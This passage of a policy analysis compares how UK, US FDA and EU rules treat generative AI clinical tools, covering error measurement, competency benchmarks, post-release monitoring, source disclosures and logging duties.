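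These proposals mostly follow the view that decisions should be based on measured error, with supervision while the measurements are being collected. That matches what 78 members of the public told the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, in workshops. Accuracy was their top priority, and they considered human oversight a critical condition.

The recommendations have no legal force. MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) promises a separate cross-government response. Staged authorisation would also not apply to note-taking tools unless the law treated them as devices. The Commission seems aware of this problem. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, it wants a clearer definition of a medical device and thinks some products that manufacturers now self-classify as Class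 I may need more oversight before use.

Most published reactions were favourable, though some came from companies that could benefit, such as Newton's Tree, which sells monitoring and praised the report's emphasis on it. Jennifer Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive, raised the more difficult point that the NHS needs the capacity and skills to monitor these tools at scale. HSSIB, England's patient-safety investigator, welcomed the report in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) and said it had opened an investigation into note-taking tools in hospitals, where it thinks the risks are not fully understood.

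The trade association techUK objects that suppliers go through overlapping safety checks and procurement procedures across the NHS, and wants one assessment that every organisation can reuse. The Commission accepted in its earlier findings that a new framework should address this. Reusing one assessment makes sense for a tool's design and general test results, but is riskier for error rates, which can change with a hospital's records and the way its staff work.

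### The FDA's discussion paper

American proposals are at an earlier stage. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, released on 18 August 2026, contains 26 questions for companies, clinicians and the public, with comments due by 19 October. It is a discussion paper, not draft guidance. FDA says it is proposing no change in policy, and it leaves open whether the ideas would need new legal powers.

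The discussion paper grew out of a November 2024 meeting of FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice does not bind the agency. FDA asked the panel what evidence generative devices need before release, how to manage their risks and how to monitor them after release. The paper covers the same subjects.

FDA would judge risk by two factors. One is how independently the software acts, from giving information, to steering the user towards an action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists some of the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low-risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital is high-risk, even though both only give information.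 Among unsupervised actions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

A disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" would not make an output less directive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that FDA is considering whether tools for patients are riskier than tools for professionals, because patients are less able to judge an answer. It raises a similar concern about generalists using a tool in place of specialists. The agency would also look at whole conversations, since a chatbot may begin with general information and end by telling the user what to do.

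Fabrication shows why the second axis matters. An invented "no known drug allergies" doesn't tell a doctor to do anything, so it would rank low on the first axis but high on the second. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the framework to ISO 14971, with independence standing in for the probability of harm. The comparison is only partly right. Independence affects whether a person catches an error but not how often the tool makes one, so FDA would still need the error rate.

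### Testing software as if it were a doctor

To get that rate, FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach. A tool that accepts any question can't be tested on every case it might meet, and doctors aren't tested that way either. Doctors pass exams, work under supervision and are checked later in their careers. FDA would adapt this process for software and test the finished product, not just the model inside it.

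The exam would be a set of benchmarks covering ten areas, with the choice depending on the product's purpose and risk. Several of the areas bear on problems that clinical tools already have:

- **Uncertainty:** confident answers on disputed or outdated information would count as safety failures.
- **Staying in scope:** a tool would fail by giving in to manipulation, but also by refusing too much.
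- **Calculation:** tests would include doses that depend on weight or kidney function.
- **Reliability:** testers would repeat and reword questions and change the order of the inputs.

The other areas include recognising emergencies, gathering information, communicating clearly and performing equally well for different groups of patients. None of the ten, as Innolitics lists them, covers whether a reader can trace a statement to a source or whether displayed reasoning reflects how the tool reached its answer, so a tool could do well on all of them without citing anything.

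Since a benchmark can't show how a tool performs in a clinic, FDA would add what it calls clinical confirmation. It describes five methods, in rising order of rigour:

1. Run the tool on past patients' data.
2. Run it alongside real care with its output hidden from staff, as Tortus did with its safeguards.
3. Test it on actors playing patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its output on real cases.
5. Carry out a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial.

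Not every device would need the last of these. FDA suggests comparing the tool with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice" when a question has no single right answer. The median-clinician standard is more lenient, but it is closer to what patients would get without the tool.

FDA would also allow a language model to grade the answers if it met the same standard of independence as a human expert. Graders would have to be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model. This would prevent GPT-5.4 from grading its own answers, for example, but it would not ensure that a grader detects omissions.

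### Less evidence before release, more afterwards

The FDA's most important question is whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for gradual changes in performance.

Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, proposed this trade at the 2024 meeting and still supports it. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients and may cost more than a young company can afford, while monitoring continues after updates and catches failures nobody predicted. The consultancy sells this kind of work, but its argument is sound, if incomplete, and NHS England's failed update shows what repeated testing can find.

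For severe errors, monitoring a sample of outputs after release can't replace a large test before release, because patients are exposed to the errors before reviewers find them. If a tool produces 10,000 summaries a day and one in 1,000 contains a major fabrication, ten dangerous summaries go out daily. Clinicians who check a random 100 summaries a day would find one about every ten days. By then, roughly 100 have reached doctors, and a single case is little evidence that the error rate has risen. At five minutes per summary, the checks also take more than eight hours a day.

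FDA's TEMPO pilot already exempts companies from authorisation before release while they collect data from real use, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent. Lenz doubts that FDA will adopt this approach more widely, because earlier guidance allowed something similar for other devices and the agency has been reluctant to use it.

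A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic can update a model that hundreds of products depend on, and FDA asks how device makers should detect such updates. FDA's options for handling changes range from a note in the maker's own records to prior FDA authorisation, with change control plans in between.

FDA suggests using confidential master files to learn more about these models. A model's developer could voluntarily give the agency details such as its architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers with permission could then refer to the file without seeing trade secrets, but they would still have to prove that their own products work. A lawyer told MedTech Dive that drug regulation has a similar system for ingredients such as gel capsules.

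The files could help FDA trace a fault to a particular version of a model, but clinicians would not see them. FDA acknowledges in a background document that developers typically can't know everything in the data they used to train a generative model, which limits what they can disclose. The agency also suspects that developers have little incentive to take part.

### Objections to the paper

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that FDA doesn't address which generative tools are devices. For a company selling a note-taker or record summariser, that question matters more than anything in FDA's paper. FDA also doesn't say how much evidence each level of risk would require, or how its two axes relate to the existing American device classes.

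Lenz's more basic objection is that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are largely new names for verification and validation, which device makers already do. In Lenz's view, makers lack a way to decide in advance what counts as a pass when a tool can word a correct answer in thousands of ways, and FDA doesn't discuss how to do that.

People outside the industry mostly want the FDA to go further. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that monitoring standards are still too loose and that vendors don't always keep their products working well. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health.

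FDA has not answered these points in detail. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance. That guidance could take a while. Covington notes that FDA published a discussion paper on medical AI in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later. Until then, companies have a reason to stay outside regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said most generative tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling only administrative work.

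### Whether FDA has authorised a generative device

In September 2026 the same spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI. A few generative products, including tools that draft radiology reports, have "breakthrough" status, but this status only gives developers closer contact with the agency during development and faster review.

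FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* shows that the agency cleared UpDoc's diabetes app on 23 December 2025 as a drug dose calculator. The company instead bills the app as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models", according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Patients talk to the app about their insulin, and it guides them through a plan that their doctor has set.

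Both accounts can be true because a language model handles only the conversation. A fixed algorithm calculates the dose, and the model cannot change it. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* never mentions a language model. It relies on software testing and on studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely, and it lists no clinical studies. The company may make certain changes without a new application, but only if the dosing logic stays fixed.

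Having an algorithm calculate the dose instead of the language model is a sensible way to prevent invented doses, much like printing a guideline's own words, but it doesn't remove every risk. Patients can report their blood sugar by voice, and if the software recorded 180 as 118, the algorithm would work correctly but use the wrong number. FDA's summary gives no error rate for the conversations.

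### Source attributes in American health records

A separate American rule, the health department's HTI-1, comes closest to requiring the disclosures that clinicians would need to judge a tool. It covers certified health-record software and has applied to decision-support tools since January 2025. A record system's developer that supplies a predictive tool must let users see a set of "source attributes", which include the tool's purpose, unsuitable uses, training data, test performance and maintenance.

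The rule binds developers that want federal certification, which most hospitals need their systems to have. It could cover a language model that makes recommendations inside the record, but not every standalone chatbot or note-taker. The attributes describe the tool in general and don't show the basis for a particular answer.

In December 2025 the department proposed removing the attributes for AI tools as part of a wider cut in certification requirements. This would save developers paperwork. Doctors probably seldom read the list of attributes while seeing patients, but a hospital's safety team can use it to compare products before buying. Without it, buyers would have to ask for the same information in their contracts, which is easier for a large hospital group than for a small clinic.

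### The European Union

EU law classifies clinical software more strictly than British law does. Under the EU's 2017 device regulation, which MHRA notes also applies in Northern Ireland, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is at least Class IIa, so an outside body must assess a tool that recommends treatments. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Software without a medical purpose is not a device, so a pure transcription tool can fall outside the EU rules too.

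The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. It treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an outside assessment. A treatment adviser in Class IIa would qualify, but a Class I tool would not. The Act's main requirements for high-risk systems cover three of the matters that reviewers argue about:

- The system must automatically record events during its use, and both its maker and the organisation using it must keep the logs they control for at least six months.
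- The instructions must give the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and help users interpret its output.
- People must be able to oversee the system, override it and stay aware of automation bias.

These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but amendments in 2026 moved the date to 2 August 2028. Tools already on sale by then are largely exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Suppliers often replace the language model inside a product, so it will matter a great deal whether a new model counts as a significant change.

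The logging duty is useful but limited, because the Act doesn't specify that a medical tool's log must keep the transcript or the tool's original draft. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, since an error such as a missing allergy might not harm anyone until the patient next needs an antibiotic.

Some transparency duties in the Act came into force earlier and apply whether or not a product is a device. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots that talk to patients have had to make clear that they are AI systems, unless this is obvious. Makers of generative tools must also mark their output in a form that software can detect, with extra time for products already on the market. Patients and hospitals can use these disclosures to identify AI output, but not to check whether it is true.

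In December 2025, the Commission also proposed a reform of device law that would stop the Act's high-risk rules from applying directly to medical devices. Manufacturers had complained about having to satisfy two overlapping laws. The change would reduce duplication, but the device regulation doesn't require logs as explicitly as the Act does, so the duty to keep them could disappear unless lawmakers added it to device law.

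### Which of the four views the rules adopt

| Rule or document | Status | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| UK device regulations, with the 2025 surveillance duties | Binding | Reporting and investigating incidents |
| MHRA on note-taking tools | Guidance | The clinician's review |
| National Commission's report | Proposal | Measured performance in use |
| US exemption for decision-support software | Binding, with FDA guidance | The clinician's ability to check the basis |
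| US source attributes in health records | Binding since 2025; removal proposed | Disclosure to users |
| FDA's discussion paper | Request for comment | Measured performance before and after release |
| EU device regulation | Binding | Outside assessment of evidence |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Enacted; applies to devices from August 2028 | Logs, instructions and human oversight |

The principle that clinicians should be able to check a tool's output has had the most legal effect so far, but mainly as a reason to exempt tools from device rules. Regulators' newer proposals rely much more on measuring errors. If regulators adopt them without changing which tools count as devices, continuous testing will apply to a tool that recommends antibiotics but may not apply to one that drafts the note recording the patient's allergies.

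None of these rules requires a tool to give a source for every statement or to show that its displayed reasoning produced its answer. Developers can't yet reliably show that the reasoning produced the answer. A hospital that wants quotations from the transcript beside each line of a note can already make them a condition of purchase.
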